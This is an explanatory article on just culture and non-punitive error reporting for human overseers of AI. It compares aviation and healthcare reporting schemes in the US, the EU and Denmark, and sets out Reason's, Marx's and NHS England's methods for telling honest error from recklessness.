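# Just culture and non-punitive error reporting for people who oversee AI

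## What is just culture, and whom would it protect in AI oversight?

In a just culture, an organisation does not punish people for honest errors but does hold them accountable for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. The approach developed in aviation and healthcare to encourage reporting, because staff who expect fair treatment are more likely to tell their employer what went wrong. Some researchers and one European supervisory authority now want something similar for overseers of AI, the people whose job is to check, correct, override or stop an AI system.

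In an invented case, a caseworker in a benefits office reviews recommendations from an AI system that assesses claims. Last week the system recommended stopping a family's housing support because it had treated a one-off back payment as regular monthly income, and the caseworker approved this along with about forty other files. Today the caseworker reads the payslips in a similar file more carefully and realises what happened. Nobody else has noticed, and the family has not appealed. The caseworker could say nothing. They could quietly correct the file, which would help the family but leave colleagues to keep approving the same mistake. Or they could tell a manager, which would create a record that they approved a decision without properly checking it.

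The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation and protects the people who report them. Its definition of just culture, in Article 2(12), fits this situation fairly well. In a just culture, nobody punishes "front-line operators or other persons" for actions, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated".

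The word "omissions" matters a great deal for overseers, since their typical mistake is to let something through. The definition judges people against their own training and experience, regardless of the size of the harm. A caseworker who had two hours' instruction on a new system would be given more leeway than one who had spent a year learning where it fails. Ordinary carelessness falls somewhere between the two halves of the definition, and much of the difficulty in applying just culture comes from such cases.

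Just culture is a middle position between punishing every error and punishing none. In the 1978 case of Alidair v Taylor, the English judge Lord Denning took the punitive view that some work demands such skill, and small lapses in it can do such damage, that a single failure to meet the standard justifies dismissal. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason objected that everybody in a hazardous job falls short at some point, so an employer who applied this rule consistently would have to dismiss them all. But he also considered a "no-blame" culture "neither feasible nor desirable", because a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or reckless non-compliance, deserve sanctions, sometimes severe ones. He added that the workforce would not find a blanket amnesty credible. People who work carefully usually want limits on what their reckless colleagues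 can do without being punished.

### Why trust comes before reporting

Reason, writing about accidents in complex, hazardous organisations, treated just culture as one part of a safety culture. The other parts are a reporting culture, in which people are prepared to report their own errors; a flexible culture, in which control can pass to the experts on the spot during an emergency; and a learning culture, in which the organisation draws the right conclusions and acts on them. Together, the four parts produce what Reason called an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what could make it fail.

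The argument for just culture starts from the fact that little goes wrong in a fairly safe organisation, so people have few reminders of the danger. The best way to stay wary, and Reason thought perhaps the only way, is to collect information about small failures. Much of that information is known to the people who do the work, but they have good reasons not to share it. Reporting takes time, management may ignore the report, and most people would rather forget an embarrassing mistake. Above all, they may fear reprisals against themselves or a colleague. People therefore need to trust the organisation before they will report failures that it can learn from.

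A just culture is fragile. Reason quotes two specialists in aviation reporting, Mike O'Leary and Sheryl Chappell, who warned that disciplining one person based on their own report could stop the flow of useful reports. Reason (2000) later made the same argument to medical readers in the *BMJ*, writing that a reporting culture depends on trust, and that trust requires a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. He thought a wholly just culture was almost certainly unattainable, but that an organisation could hope that most of its members believe they will usually get justice.

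The reports a just culture is meant to encourage are often about near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, either because somebody caught the problem or because of luck. The aviation regulation covers near misses because its definition of a reportable "occurrence" includes events that could endanger an aircraft if nobody corrected them. Reason gives the example of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi in 1975. Air traffic control cleared the crew to "seven five zero zero" feet. The co-pilot heard "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, which was about 300 feet below the ground at that unusually high airfield. When the aircraft came out of cloud, the crew saw the ground just over 200 feet below. The captain reacted in time, but the co-pilot's mistake would have been the same if the captain had reacted too late.

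In the benefits office, a near miss would be a caseworker spotting the misread back payment just before approving the file. They could easily correct it and move on to the next file without telling anyone.

### Who oversees AI

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Roel Dobbe (2022) made an early case for bringing just culture to AI. He built on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, especially her lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety". Dobbe also noted that people leave reporting systems unused because the interface is confusing, nobody follows up, or they fear that someone will use the information against them or somebody else. But he made his proposal for whole organisations that build and run AI, and left open how just culture would work for the individual who reviews an AI's output.

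Few of these people would call themselves overseers. A radiologist reads a mammogram with an AI system's suggested assessment on the screen. A recruiter works through a list of applicants that software has already ranked. A caseworker approves or rejects recommendations on benefits. All three have, at least in principle, some time to think before the output takes effect. A safety driver in a self-driving test vehicle may have a second or two. Software agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little prompting, such as changing code or answering customers. A person who supervises them may approve a few steps in advance and learn about the rest from a log.

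They share a tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, which psychologists call automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with the help of AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced readers. If experienced readers make this mistake too, it is harder to treat a wrongly accepted suggestion as one person's failing.

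Outsiders often blame the operator for a system's failure. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the title phrase of *Moral Crumple Zones* to describe a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. News coverage focused on operator error, even though the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank.

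This matters for just culture because an overseer who expects to become the crumple zone has good reason to keep quiet about errors. The EDPS similarly concluded that supervising staff should not become "convenient scapegoats", and that an organisation will foster more open reporting if it examines its alerts, procedures and tools after a failure.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

In the European Union, human oversight is a legal requirement for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, public benefits and medicine. The main provision is Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text. It obliges the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do their job. They should be able to:

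- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

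Article 26(2) places a second duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The European Union has postponed both provisions until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The provisions also do not cover everyone described above. Article 14 does not cover the safety driver, because road vehicles come under separate product legislation. Whether it covers someone supervising software agents depends on what the agents are for.

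These duties fall on companies and public bodies, so a caseworker who misses an error has not broken Article 14. But neither provision deals with what an employer may do to that caseworker afterwards. This is a real gap, because authority on paper can mean little in practice. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy professionals, reported in 2026 that compliance teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that it satisfies Article 26(2). A chart may show that the caseworker has the power to reject a recommendation, but not whether the last person to use that power got into trouble. The EDPS argued that operators can only exercise real control if they do not fear open or implied consequences for overriding the system.

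Some official guidance now goes further than the Act. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks EU institutions whether they have a formal mechanism that lets operators halt an entire system "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". The checklist is a self-assessment tool and creates no rights. This protection also covers only people who stop the system, and the caseworker in the invented case let an error through. For someone who did that, the checklist offers a more general principle, that failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating".

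### Why a wrong approval is hard to see

When an overseer rejects an AI system's output, the disagreement leaves a trace, so someone can count the overrides and ask what prompted them. The EDPS checklist recommends recording and analysing all of them. When an overseer accepts a wrong output, the record contains a recommendation and an approval, just as it would if the output were right. Article 26 obliges deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the entry will probably still exist, but someone would have to work through the case again to discover the error.

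Organisations can audit a sample of decisions, and the checklist gives 10% as an example rate. If the sample is random, auditors at that rate will never see about nine in ten wrong approvals. Overall agreement rates also do little to reveal these errors. The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, which police in Spain use to assess domestic violence risk. According to an external audit, officers accepted what it recommended 95% of the time. That figure may reflect a good tool or inattentive officers, and it does not identify the cases where officers agreed with a mistake.

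Aviation has an advantage here because there are limits on how an aircraft should fly, and a computer can check whether a flight stayed within them. Reason describes how British Airways scanned the flight data recorders of its aircraft for events outside safe norms, which revealed certain problems whether or not a pilot reported them. A decision on housing support often has no such independent measure, and if one existed, the office could have built it into the system.

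People affected by a wrong decision sometimes notice and may appeal. But a job applicant whom the software ranked too low will rarely know it, and a claimant who is overpaid has little reason to complain. Even a wrongful refusal may not stand out. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) puts the share of incorrect denials in the US food stamps programme at 44%. That figure covers the whole programme, not AI in particular, but it suggests that one more wrongful denial could easily seem normal.

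If a safety driver fails to brake, there may be a collision, and an investigation will follow whether or not the driver wants to talk. But when the caseworker, the recruiter or often the radiologist makes a mistake, they may for a while be the only person who knows. Even they won't know about every error, since the same automation bias that led them to accept an output can keep them from looking at it again. The caseworker found last week's mistake only because they happened to get a similar file.

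## How do aviation and healthcare protect people who report errors?

In December 2000 the Danish government introduced a bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2000), to make pilots, air traffic controllers and others report small irregularities in their work. The government explained that these irregularities usually go undiscovered unless the person involved reports them. Penalties for silence would therefore achieve little by themselves, because the authorities would seldom know that anyone had kept silent. The Danish aviation authority believed it would get enough reports only if it offered both freedom from punishment and confidentiality.

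Other reporting systems offer different protections. An organisation can hide a reporter's name, waive a penalty or keep the report out of legal proceedings, and a person may get one of these without the others.

### A report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, and everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. Their company warned its own pilots but had no way to share the details with other airlines' pilots.

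The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA would run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and receive the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their certificates, so they have reason not to report their own errors to it. NASA has no such powers. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an FAA advisory circular, sets out the current terms and explains that the FAA expected people to share more information if NASA handled the raw reports and kept everyone involved anonymous. The system opened in April 1976 and has since received over 2.3 million reports.

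Suppose an airline pilot mishears a clearance, descends 600 feet too low, notices and climbs back, with no other aircraft nearby. The pilot fills in a form online or mails a paper one to NASA. The identification strip at the top of the form has the pilot's name and contact details, and NASA stamps the strip with the date of receipt.

Two analysts screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They have worked as pilots, controllers or mechanics, but NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline while they are analysts. They first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident, because NASA promises no confidentiality for either. NASA leaves the reporter's name on these reports and forwards those about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board,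 which investigates accidents.

If the report points to a fixable hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever is responsible for it. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA has no authority to correct safety problems itself, so it depends on others to cooperate.

An analyst may also phone the pilot to clear up a detail, which is possible only because the report arrives with a name. NASA then deletes everything that might identify the pilot or anyone else in the report, a step known as de-identification. It returns the strip to the pilot, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. Only a coded record remains, which may go into a public database. The report is therefore confidential at first, while NASA knows the name and protects it, and anonymous once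 NASA no longer has the name. According to the FAA, nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

### What the FAA waives

The pilot may still need the strip, because the FAA could hear about the descent from somebody else, such as the controller who saw it on radar. A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use the pilot's report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action, except where the report concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA remains free to act on what it learns elsewhere, and it may formally find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the case meets four conditions:

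- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have done.

The stamped strip proves that the person filed a report. The FAA waives the penalty because it considers filing a report a sign of "a constructive attitude", which it expects to prevent future violations.

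Because of the ten-day limit, a pilot often has to decide whether to report before knowing whether anyone else noticed the mistake, so filing is the safe choice. NASA encourages this with the slogan "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!" The five-year condition weakens the incentive to report. If the FAA makes a finding and waives the penalty, that finding would seem to rule out a second waiver for five years, so the pilot has less to gain from reporting again during that time.

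Luck also affects who gets the waiver. Under today's terms, the crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 could have asked for one, but not if they had clipped it and survived, even though their misunderstanding would have been the same. Excluding accidents makes some sense in a system meant to collect information, since the authorities will hear about a crash anyway, but it is harder to defend as a judgement of what the crew deserved.

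The waiver covers only the FAA's own penalties, so it does not stop an airline from disciplining its pilot. It also does not apply to air traffic controllers who come under a separate reporting programme. Companies can also set up reporting programmes, under arrangements that the FAA extended in *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program to Support Corporate Safety Management Systems* (2026).

### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

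Unlike ASRS, which is voluntary, Denmark's system made reporting mandatory and gave immunity to those who reported. Danish pilots had already been filing reports for years, but nothing protected them from prosecution or stopped the press from obtaining the reports on request, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article on an aviation safety reference site, adds that fear of sanctions kept people from reporting cases in which aircraft had come too close together.

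Denmark's parliament changed the law in May 2001, unanimously according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). The new law allowed the transport minister to require reports of irregularities that had not led to an accident or incident (Folketinget, 2001). Anyone who reported as required could not be punished for the matter under the aviation rules the law listed. Officials had to keep the reports secret or face criminal punishment, and the reports were exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Parliament also added a requirement to the bill that the aviation authority publish its own reports on the information it received, which gave the public some information in place of access to individual cases.

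Combining a duty to report one's own errors with immunity solved a legal problem. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to a fair trial includes protection against self-incrimination, which limits how far a state can compel people to provide information and then use it to punish them. The government told parliament that its solution avoided any conflict with this case law. Without immunity, the duty would have been much more open to legal challenge.

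The law also gave people a strong reason to report their own mistakes. The government noted in the Folketinget bill that people could still be punished for violations that only someone else reported. If a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller was protected from punishment as long as they reported it too. According to SKYbrary, they had 72 hours to do so.

Naviair, which provides air traffic control in Denmark, had to keep reports confidential in an organisation where everyone knows everyone. The supervisor on duty puts each report in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. For serious cases, the investigators collect the radar and voice recordings, interview the controller face to face and write recommendations within ten weeks. Most of them still work as controllers, which gives them some credibility with the people they interview. They tell management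 the reporter's name only if the report shows gross negligence, substance abuse or diminished competence.

The last of these exceptions is less harsh than it sounds, but the employer may still retrain the controller, limit the positions they can work or withdraw their certification. According to SKYbrary, these measures are not punishment, because their purpose is to restore competence or let the person leave the job with dignity. A controller who loses their certification may still feel punished, but it would make little sense to leave someone in a job after finding that they can no longer do it safely.

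### A report under the EU regulation

Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended a similar approach across the European Union. If the pilot who descended too low were the captain of a European airliner, he or she would be legally required to report the event within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, provided that it may represent a significant risk to safety and falls within the categories in Article 4. The same duty applies to many others, including air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and the people who fuel and load aircraft.

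Article 5 adds a voluntary channel for reports that the mandatory one doesn't cover. It is open to people who have no duty to report and to people who perceive a hazard but have no event to describe. Airlines and other aviation organisations, national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency must all run both channels, but they may combine them in a single system.

The captain's report normally goes to the airline first. This differs greatly from the American design, because an employer has far more power over a pilot than NASA does. Under Article 6, the airline must appoint one or more people to handle reports independently and keep identities confidential. Article 16(2) allows them to share personal details with other staff only where "absolutely necessary" to investigate the event for safety purposes. In the regulation's preamble, the EU legislators suggested clearly separating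 the department that handles reports from the rest of the company. Very small operators may struggle to do this, so the regulation allows small organisations to share the work with similar ones.

The airline has its own 72 hours to send the details to the national authority or, in some cases, the EU agency. It must then analyse the event and decide what to change. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send any preliminary results within 30 days of the captain's report and should normally finish the analysis within three months. It must also regularly tell its staff what it has done about reported events. The legislators expected this feedback to encourage more reports.

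The national database may hold only what the regulation calls "disidentified" information, which excludes personal data such as names and addresses. The regulation defines "anonymisation" more strictly, as also removing the organisation's name and any other detail from which a reader could infer who was involved. The difference matters at a small airline, where colleagues might be able to work out who was in the cockpit from the date and route of a flight.

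### What the EU regulation protects

Under Article 15, national authorities, the EU agency and aviation organisations may not share or use the information in the report to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. They must also keep it confidential.

Article 16 then protects people more directly, including those whom the report mentions:

- Under paragraph 6, member states must refrain from bringing proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they know about only because somebody reported them. National criminal law takes precedence over this rule.
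- Under paragraph 7, if disciplinary or administrative proceedings go ahead anyway, nobody may use the information in the report against the reporter or the people it mentions.
- Under paragraph 9, employers may not subject staff to "any prejudice" on the basis of what the reporter told them. This covers contractors as well as employees.

These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or extreme carelessness. Member states may offer more protection but not less. Paragraph 5 still allows member states and the EU agency to take any action needed for safety. The preamble includes the same principle in general terms and does not limit it to public authorities, so an airline could probably send the captain for retraining, much as Naviair would retrain a controller.

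Employers might penalise people in ways that fall short of formal discipline. Traficom's *Just culture*, guidance from the Finnish transport authority, rules out discriminating against a person, obstructing their work or taking any measure that somebody could interpret as a penalty, if the reason is that the person complied with the regulation.

Paragraph 6 is weaker than the American waiver in one respect. If a controller saw the descent on radar and told the authorities, the pilot's own report would still protect them from a fine or suspension in the United States, provided they met the FAA's conditions. In Europe, paragraph 6 would not prevent proceedings, because the authority would no longer know about the descent "only" from the report. Paragraph 7 would still keep the report itself out of those proceedings, so the pilot would be no worse off for having reported.

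Denmark's 2001 law resembled the American approach on this point, because people who reported themselves received immunity even if somebody else had reported the event. In a later bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om luftfart* (2020), the government proposed to bring the Danish rule into line with the EU's. The bill would protect people only for simple negligence, and only if others had learned of the matter solely through the report. It would also stop the state from punishing people for failing to report an event they had caused intentionally or through gross negligence. This follows from the same concern about self-incrimination, since it is hard to require people to report themselves without giving them immunity.

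### Rules inside the company

Most pilots will deal with their employer long before they deal with a court. Article 16(11) therefore requires every aviation organisation to consult staff representatives and then adopt internal rules explaining how it guarantees just culture, particularly the ban on prejudice. But the regulation gives little detail on what those rules should include.

The *European Corporate Just Culture Declaration* fills some of the gaps in the regulation. It is non-binding and has 15 principles, which its signatories promise to encourage their member organisations to follow. It says companies should start by assuming that staff act in the interest of safety. When they assess an individual, they should apply the regulation's test of training and experience and disregard the outcome. Their rules should name who decides whether behaviour was unacceptable and explain how they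 decide. The declaration also recommends supporting staff who face outside proceedings over an event they reported, which the regulation does not require.

Its last principle, perhaps the most practical, is that companies should regularly compare the maturity of their rules with how staff perceive the just culture at work.

Staff who believe their employer has broken the rules can complain to a national body under Article 16(12), and nobody may penalise them for complaining. They can also inform the European Commission. The national body advises the relevant authorities about remedies or penalties where appropriate, but Article 16(12) does not give it the power to reverse a demotion or dismissal, so whether a dismissed pilot can get their job back depends largely on national law.

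### American healthcare protects the document

Suppose a nurse in an American hospital programmes an infusion pump to deliver ten times the prescribed dose, and a colleague notices before the pump starts. If the nurse reports this, the hospital can investigate why the mistake was so easy to make. It might discover that the pump's display hides the decimal point, or that two nurses on another ward had reported the same problem. But a written analysis of the hospital's own failings would also be useful to a lawyer for any patient the same pump later harmed.

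Congress addressed this fear with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. *Understanding Patient Safety Organizations*, from the law firm Mitchell Williams, describes the background to the Act as a "culture of blame" that discouraged healthcare providers from sharing information and learning from mistakes. The Act created patient safety organisations, public or private bodies that collect safety reports from many providers, look for patterns and propose improvements. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality keeps the official list.

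The nurse files a report in the hospital's internal safety system, and the hospital collects it, along with its own analysis, to send to one of these organisations. This material is called patient safety work product. The US health department's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product* explains that the term covers information the Act makes both privileged and confidential. Privilege stops a court or other body from demanding the material or using it as evidence, while confidentiality stops the people who hold it from disclosing it voluntarily.

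The privilege, as written, is broad. Under the U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* (2020), it overrides other federal, state and local law, subject to listed exceptions. A patient's lawyer cannot obtain the protected material through a subpoena or through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. A body that brings disciplinary proceedings against a healthcare provider cannot subpoena it either. Someone who discloses it without permission may have to pay a civil penalty. HHS's Office for Civil Rights enforces this rule, according to the department's web page *The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*.

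The Act's privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so a lawyer can still use that record to show what dose the pump delivered. *AHRQ Clarifies Immunity Provisions of the Patient Safety Act* (Relias Media, 2016) points out that the privilege also excludes information a provider collects because another law requires it. This is almost the reverse of Danish aviation, where the law both requires reports and protects them. An American hospital has to keep its compulsory reports separate from its protected ones, and a sorting mistake could expose an analysis that staff believed was safe. The privilege also has a narrow exception for criminal proceedings, and courts have applied the protections unevenly, according to Faben (2024), a Pennsylvania lawyer who defends healthcare providers.

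The Act protects the nurse less than it protects the hospital. It forbids employers to retaliate against someone for reporting in good faith, but it does not waive any penalty for the error. A manager who learns about the wrong dose from the colleague or the pump's log could still discipline the nurse. In the American aviation system, by contrast, filing a report can spare the pilot a penalty.

### Danish healthcare protects the reporter

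In 2003 Denmark also passed a Patient Safety Act, which took effect in January 2004 and later became part of the general Health Act. It requires healthcare staff to report adverse events, including near misses, and protects them much as the aviation law protected controllers. A report may not lead to discipline by their employer, supervisory action by the health authorities, or criminal penalties from the courts.

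A Danish nurse would report the pump error to the local health authority, which analyses such reports with the hospital. A de-identified version then goes to a national body so that other hospitals can learn from it. The nurse could also report anonymously, but then the analysts couldn't ask the nurse questions.

The words "as a result of the report" limit this protection. If a patient complains about the same event, the complaint is handled separately, and the authorities can act on what it reveals. Much like the European pilot, the nurse is no worse off for reporting but can still face action based on information from another source.

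### The design choices compared

| Design choice | ASRS (US aviation) | Regulation 376/2014 (EU aviation) | Act of 2005 (US healthcare) | Health Act (Danish healthcare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives reports** | NASA, which has no power to penalise the reporter | Usually independent handlers at the reporter's employer, then the national authority or EU agency | The healthcare provider, then a patient safety organisation | The local health authority, then a national body |
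| **Confidential or anonymous** | Confidential at first, then anonymous once NASA returns the strip | Confidential, with no personal details in the national database | Confidential, with penalties for wrongful disclosure | Confidential, or anonymous if the reporter prefers |
| **What is waived** | FAA fines and certificate suspensions, even if the FAA has another source | State proceedings over inadvertent infringements known only from the report; prejudice by the employer based on the report | No penalty for the error; the Act keeps the report out of most proceedings and bars retaliation for reporting | Discipline, supervisory action and criminal penalties that result from the report |
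| **What is excluded** | Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, lack of competence, and pilots with a recent finding against them | Wilful misconduct and extreme carelessness; national criminal law takes precedence over the bar on proceedings | Medical records, information collected under other legal duties, and some evidence of crimes | Action based on another source, such as a patient's complaint |
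| **Who investigates** | NASA analyses reports; the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents | The organisation, under the authority's supervision; a separate safety body investigates accidents and serious incidents | The provider and the patient safety organisation | The hospital and the local health authority |

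## How is an honest error told apart from recklessness?

Most of the protections for pilots, controllers and nurses don't cover serious misconduct, so someone has to decide whether a particular mistake counts as that. Reason uses two legal concepts, recklessness and negligence. A reckless person takes a deliberate and unjustifiable risk. A surgeon who knows that an operation might kill the patient is not reckless if the operation is worth the risk. A negligent person fails to foresee and avoid what a reasonable and prudent person would have foreseen and avoided, whatever they were thinking at the time. Someone who picks up a gun they believe is unloaded, points it at another person and pulls the trigger may well be negligent.

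An assessor who suspects recklessness has to find out what the person knew. To judge negligence, the assessor has to decide what the person should have known, which tends to look much clearer after the event.

### Reason's decision tree

Reason designed his decision tree for accidents and for serious incidents in which people narrowly averted a bad outcome. Several unsafe acts may contribute to one accident, and the assessor works through the questions separately for each.

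| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person do what they intended to do? | Go to the next question | Go to the question about substances |
| Did they intend the consequences? | Sabotage, malevolent damage or similar | Go to the next question |
| Were they under the influence of an unauthorised substance? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if they took it for a medical condition | Go to the next question |
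| Were they knowingly violating safe operating procedures? | Possible reckless violation if the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise a system-induced violation | Go to the next question |
| Do they pass the substitution test? | Go to the next question | System-induced error if their training, selection or experience was deficient; otherwise a possible negligent error |
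| Do they have a history of unsafe acts? | Blameless error, but they need training or counselling | Blameless error |

How much blame someone deserves for taking unauthorised substances depends partly on why they took them. The co-pilot who misheard the clearance near Nairobi in 1975 was treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that can cause drowsiness and nausea. Reason considered this reprehensible, but less so than taking drugs for pleasure.

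For a slip, such as reaching for the wrong switch, the assessor asks whether the person was already breaking a safety procedure on purpose, since nobody chooses the slip itself. If they were, Reason holds them more responsible for the slip, because they should have realised that the violation made errors more likely. He is more lenient when the procedure was wrong or unworkable and people had to break it to get the job done.

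The substitution test comes from Neil Johnston. The assessor imagines replacing the person with somebody from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience, then asks whether the replacement would probably have behaved any differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If the answer is no, Johnston saw no useful role for blame. Reason suggested also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made a similar error.

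These two questions set different standards. Nearly every slip would pass Reason's version, because few honest professionals could be sure that they would never pick up the wrong syringe. Johnston's is harder to pass, because most colleagues would probably have picked up the right one.

A person can fail the test without having been reckless. Reason thought the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster would have failed it. But the technician was hardworking and largely self-taught, and had picked up bad habits without adequate training or supervision, so Reason classified the act as a system-induced error.

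Reason thought sabotage and the dangerous use of alcohol or drugs clearly deserved severe sanctions. He described a grey area from substance abuse with mitigating circumstances to possible negligent error, including both kinds of violation. He treated the remaining categories as blameless unless there were aggravating factors, and estimated that they cover perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts.

### Marx's three categories

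David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, did much to bring just culture into American healthcare. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he sorts behaviour into three categories and illustrates them with driving and hospital work:

- Human error is inadvertent, like drifting over the speed limit without noticing. The usual advice is to console the person and look for ways to improve the system.
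- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person has convinced themselves is acceptable. A nurse might skip the second identity check because she knows who her patient is. Managers should coach her, and find out what makes the shortcut attractive.
- Reckless behaviour is a choice to put others in harm's way, like driving drunk. Marx considers punishment appropriate here, whether or not anyone was hurt.

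Marx's categories have changed. His 2001 primer for healthcare executives had four, according to PSNet's *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"* (2017): human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations. By 2019 he listed five behaviours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021). The three-category version drops the separate heading for knowing violations, which fits his view that breaking a rule is sometimes right for the patient.

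Marx also accepts that what counts as reckless can change. Everyone in a hospital would call a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing in before an operation. Yet Marx put doctors' compliance with hand-hygiene standards on ward rounds at close to 50%, and nobody lost their hospital privileges over it. An outsider might see recklessness in both cases. He argued that a hospital can declare a shortcut reckless only if it is prepared to enforce that judgment, because staff will soon notice if it isn't.

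### The NHS tests

NHS England's *A just culture guide* turned Reason's work into five tests for managers who were considering action against a member of staff. They covered:

1. Deliberate harm: did the person intend to cause harm?
2. Health: are there signs of substance abuse, or of physical or mental illness?
3. Foresight: was there an agreed protocol, was it workable and in routine use, and did the person knowingly depart from it?
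4. Substitution: would peers have behaved the same way, did the person miss relevant training, or did senior staff fail to supervise?
5. Mitigation: were there significant mitigating circumstances?

If the answer to even one of the foresight test's three questions was no, NHS England advised that singling out the individual was unlikely to be appropriate. Only someone with no excuse under any of the tests faced management action, which could range from extra training to disciplinary proceedings.

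NHS England has since replaced the guide with its *Being fair tool* (2025). Managers can use it only after a systems-based review of the incident has begun and has raised concerns about an individual. A member of the patient safety team and someone from the workforce team must then work through the questions together. The substitution test now comes first, while the question about deliberate harm comes third and also covers recklessness and wilful neglect. As a result, managers look for explanations that would apply to anyone in the job before they consider the person's motives.

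NHS England also dropped the question of whether the person knowingly departed from the protocol, so someone who broke a sound rule by accident can no longer be cleared on that ground. If their peers would have acted differently, managers may go on to the remaining tests and could end up considering discipline, even without any sign of recklessness.

### The threshold in European aviation

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 has no decision tree, but Article 16(10) specifies when people lose its protection. One ground is "wilful misconduct". The other is a long description of extreme carelessness, with three elements that must all be present:

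- The person showed a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk". A minor or debatable lapse is not enough, and neither is a risk that was hard to see.
- There was a "profound failure of professional responsibility" to take the care that was "evidently required in the circumstances". This ties the standard to the person's job and to the conditions they faced.
- The conduct either caused foreseeable damage to a person or property, or seriously compromised aviation safety.

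The regulation doesn't specify to whom the risk must be obvious. A pilot who overlooked an obvious warning could arguably meet the description without choosing to take a risk, and Marx would probably call that human error. The third element also makes the consequences relevant again, although a near miss can satisfy it if the danger was serious enough.

This wording came out of a dispute over the term "gross negligence", which the EU's previous directive on occurrence reporting had used for its exception. The European Transport Workers' Federation complained that member states interpreted the term differently (ETF, 2014). When the European Parliament approved the new text in February 2014, the federation announced that the term had been removed from the definition of just culture. But the published regulation still includes it in that definition, in Article 2(12). The unions did better in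 Article 16(10), which determines who loses protection and doesn't use the term.

### One wrong vial

In *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?*, Sidney Dekker (2008), a safety researcher then at Lund University in Sweden, describes an anaesthetist who needed to reverse a drug that had paralysed a patient during surgery. The paralysing drug and the reversal drug lay side by side in a drawer, and both vials had yellow labels and yellow caps. The anaesthetist took the wrong one and gave the patient more of the paralysing drug, but the patient suffered no harm. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and all knew about the danger, but none had spoken out.

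On these facts, Reason's tree and Marx's categories lead to much the same conclusion. The anaesthetist did not intend to pick up that vial. Assuming he had taken no drugs and was breaking no rule, he passes the substitution test easily, because his colleagues had done the same. Reason would call this a blameless error, and would recommend some training if the anaesthetist had a history of such slips. For Marx it is human error, so the department should console the anaesthetist and sort out the drawer.

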